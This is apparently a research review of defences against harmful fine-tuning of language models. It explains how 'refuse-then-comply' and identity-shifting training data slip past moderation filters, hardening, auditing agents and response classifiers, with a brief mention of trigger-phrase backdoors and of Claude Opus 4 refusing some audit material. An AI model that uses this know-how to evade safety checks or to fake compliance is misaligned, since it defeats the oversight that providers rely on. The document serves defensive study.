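A moderation filter takes little compute, since the provider runs a classifier only once over each example. It is also one of the few defences tested directly against this attack, but it failed, as OpenAI's filter flagged only 10.2% of the refuse-then-comply examples.

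Such filters rely on pointwise detection, which means they judge each training example or response separately. A single example in which a model needlessly refuses a question about ice cream and then answers it looks merely clumsy. Thousands of examples doing the same thing on unrelated subjects reveal the attack, but a filter that scores each one alone cannot detect the repetition. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem is general by building attacks in which every training example, request and response looks innocent by itself.

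Refuse-then-comply data should be easier to catch than that, because most versions include a system prompt that tells the model to refuse and then comply. A reviewer looking for strange instructions might become suspicious after one example, but a moderation filter may miss the data because it checks for harmful text.

### Changing the training

Kazdan and colleagues tested one training-stage defense against this attack, the loss that restrains the first few tokens. On Llama-3-8B with this defense, refuse-then-comply training still had an attack success rate of 59%, compared with 24% for affirmative-opening training and 7% for identity-shifting training.

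Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, take a different approach and judge each example by its likely effect on the model. The provider first fine-tunes on all the customer's data and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, the provider scores every example x:

score(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

L(x) is the fine-tuning loss on the example, and S is a measure of the model's safety. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. In practice, the method first adjusts ∇L(x) as the training algorithm would. Training moves the weights against ∇L, so if the two gradients point the same way, learning the example makes the model less safe. The provider removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the original model on the rest and tests again, changing the cut-off if necessary. If no cut-off produces a model that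 is both safe and useful, the provider rejects the job.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 identity-shifting examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries. The attack success rate was 75% with no defence, 29% when OpenAI's moderation filter screened the data, and 1% with GradShield. The model learned to summarize equally well in all three cases. When the 100 examples were openly harmful instead, GradShield cut the rate from 98% to 1%.

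Scoring the data takes about as much computation as one training pass, which Hu and colleagues count as 25% extra for a four-pass job. That figure excludes retraining, so a job that fails its first safety test takes more than twice the usual computation. An honest customer's job will usually pass and need almost no extra computation.

GradShield was not tested on refuse-then-comply data, and its scoring seems poorly suited to such data. For ease of computation, S is defined as the model's preference for "I" over "Sure" as the first token of a response to a harmful request. Refuse-then-comply examples teach the model to open with a refusal, so many of them could score as good for safety. They also make up the whole dataset, while GradShield works best when most of the data are clean. When 90% of the examples were openly harmful, the attack success rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering.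 The safety test on the finished model might still catch the refuse-then-comply attack if it uses the customer's system prompt.

A provider can also harden the model before any customer fine-tunes it. One such method is Booster, which Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, compared with related methods. At each step of safety training, Booster computes the gradient g_h on some harmful examples, takes a small trial step that would make the model better at producing them, and computes the gradient again at that point, giving g̃_h. It then undoes the trial step and updates the model using

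g = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the ordinary safety gradient and λ sets the strength of the protection. The difference in brackets is large where a single harmful step would make fast progress. Including it steers the model toward weights from which harmful training progresses slowly. This makes safety training roughly three times as expensive, but the provider pays only once.

After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a Llama-2-7B model hardened with Booster still refused five of the ten harmful test prompts, more than any other version that Akram and colleagues tried. With so few prompts and only one training run per version, this result shows little more than that Booster can have some effect.

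Larger tests are discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied Booster and five other hardening methods to four open models, then trained each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. All 72 runs on hardened models left the model more harmful than it was at the start. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model. One method kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr-7B, but the hardened model was much less capable than the unprotected version from the start. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each method protects only against an attack of limited size, and that an attacker can keep training until the protection fails.

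That attacker only trained for longer and did not adapt to the defense. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), earlier work has found that adaptive fine-tuning, designed to keep the model capable, defeats this whole class of defenses. Even a short attack can be enough. In *INSEP* (2026), after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a small Llama model, the harm score under every defense was within 0.07 of the unprotected model's.

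These results come from attackers who hold the model's weights and train on openly harmful data, which a service would try to block. A service's customers have less freedom, so hardening might work better against them. But none of these studies tested hardening against refuse-then-comply data, and Booster prepares a model to withstand training on harmful examples, which this attack doesn't use.

### Auditing the finished model

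Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a provider can examine the data and the model together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job and scores its risk from 0 to 10. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. (The more capable Claude Opus 4 had stricter safeguards and refused to engage with some of the material.)

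The agent had six tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, send the same request to the original and fine-tuned models, and run Python code. It could also run HEx-PHI, either in its standard form or adapted to the suspected attack, for example by adding the system prompt from the training data.

The team tested the agent on eight attacks and five benign jobs, all of which they had run through OpenAI's service. The attacks included refuse-then-comply training on GPT-4.1 and identity-shifting training on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two others hid harmful exchanges in a secret code, and one mixed a few persona examples into ordinary data. Two more trained on insecure computer code, one of which was designed to produce bad behavior only after a trigger phrase. The last used number sequences written by a misaligned model. The benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer,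 questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm when the threshold was set to allow different rates of false positives (alarms on benign jobs).

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
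|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and model queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark, summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a reviewer, with data and queries | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is that audits detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That rate represents one false alarm in 100 benign audits, and ruling it out cuts detection to 6.2%. A more stable approach was to run ten audits and have a second agent read their conclusions, investigate further and give the final score. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, although the agents could only read the data and query the models. The five benign fine-tuning jobs tested are a small sample of what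 real customers might upload.

The agent worked out from the training data that the refuse-then-comply attack's system prompt was meant to make the model seem to follow safety rules and then answer harmful requests anyway. It then used that prompt to ask both the original GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model for a phishing email. The original model refused, followed the prompt's format up to where the answer should begin, and refused again. The fine-tuned model refused once and then wrote the email.

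For this request, the system prompt alone was not enough, and the training changed the outcome. But one request to GPT-4.1 doesn't show how much the prompt contributed on GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku.

At the 1% threshold, the agent caught every attack in at least some of its audits. The 56.2% is an average over eight very different attacks, so we can't infer from it how often a provider would catch refuse-then-comply training. The subliminal attack, which uses number sequences, was the hardest to detect.

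A standard benchmark can miss an attack because a fine-tuned model may misbehave only when a request resembles its training data. A model that has learned to answer in code may still refuse a harmful question in plain English, and a refuse-then-comply model may still refuse without its system prompt. The customer knows how to trigger the behavior, but the provider has to work it out from the data, which is why the adapted benchmark helped so much.

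Whether a flagged job counts as a false alarm depends partly on the definition of "benign". Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as training Llama-3-8B on HelpSteer did, so an agent that reports a "benign" job as dangerous may be right about the model even if the customer meant no harm. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The agent also gave the protein model high risk scores because it judged that the data contained false medical information. Giving the agent more tools made it better at finding such weaknesses, and a strong enough agent can get harmful answers from almost any model.

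A 1% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 jobs would include 100 attacks, of which the agent would catch about 56. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so around one alarm in 19 would be real. The agent would therefore be more useful for choosing which jobs a person should check than for blocking jobs automatically.

Cost is a minor obstacle. An audit using only the data and model queries took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a reviewer would cost somewhat over $10. A more serious concern is that attackers could write training data to confuse or manipulate the auditing agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

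### Checking responses during use

A provider can still check a model's responses once customers are using it. Kazdan and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, and let it block a whole response if it detected harm. The table shows the attack success rate without and with Llama Guard.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
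| Ordinary HelpSteer | 47% → 25% | 34% → 21% | 60% → 13% |
| Affirmative-opening | 56% → 19% | 37% → 26% | 79% → 74% |
| Identity-shifting | 73% → 11% | 49% → 11% | 69% → 9% |
| Refuse-then-comply | 56% → 47% | 35% → 31% | 66% → 37% |
| Harmful data | 96% → 82% | 98% → 47% | 98% → 58% |

Refuse-then-comply training kept a success rate of 31% to 47%. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that the opening refusal misled Llama Guard into treating the whole response as harmless. This is plausible, but it can't be the only reason the classifier missed harmful answers. The Llama model trained on openly harmful data rarely refused, and Llama Guard still let through most of its harmful responses. On Mistral, Llama Guard also did worse against affirmative-opening training, which contains no refusals, than against refuse-then-comply training. Deleting the refusals and rerunning the classifier would test the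 explanation directly.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, use the model's own ability to recognize harm to check its response repeatedly as it is generated. Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with special markers showing where each turn begins. Safety training teaches a model to decide, just after the marker that opens its own turn, whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this marker again partway through a harmful response often makes the model refuse to continue.

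In the simpler version of the defense, the provider pauses the response at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the marker into a temporary copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the provider stops the response. Otherwise, the provider discards the copy and the original response continues.

In the stronger version, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity at the inserted marker to detect whether the response so far is harmful, before the model writes anything more. The team trained it on about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations. The same kind of classifier worked less well on the last ordinary token of the response, so the marker seems to make information about harmfulness easier to detect.

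On Gemma-2-9B, the team prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often each method stopped the response. Across four sets of harmful requests, the unprotected model refused at most 1.3% of the time. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method to recover from harmful openings refused 47% to 61% of the time. The simpler marker check stopped 79% to 94% of responses, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7%. On eight sets of harmless questions, the classifier raised false alarms at most 1.8% of the time.

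After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful responses with 100 prefilled tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama-2. By contrast, 50 steps on Alpaca cut the refusal rate of the recovery-trained Gemma from 90% to 10%. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long response, while an external classifier can take nearly half a second to process 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text may still reach the user before the first check.

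Zhang and colleagues did not test refuse-then-comply training, which could lead a provider using the simpler version to block harmless answers. A model that has learned to open every answer with a refusal might refuse after every inserted marker, whether or not the response is harmful. The classifier may be more likely to work because it doesn't depend on the model's words. But this training might also change the internal activity at the marker, since the model now prepares to refuse harmless requests there too.

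### Who can still fine-tune a model

Fewer customers can now attempt such an attack through OpenAI. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and in July it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI retires the underlying models.

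OpenAI's stated reason is that customers have less need for fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, quoted an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats".

OpenAI's newest models were apparently not open to fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini, including its fine-tuned versions, for shutdown in October 2026. The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform doesn't affect services that other companies run.

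A fine-tuning service's defences don't protect models with public weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it directly on harmful data, with no filter or audit, and run it without any check on its responses. Only defences built into the weights remain, such as hardening, and further training has mostly worn these away.
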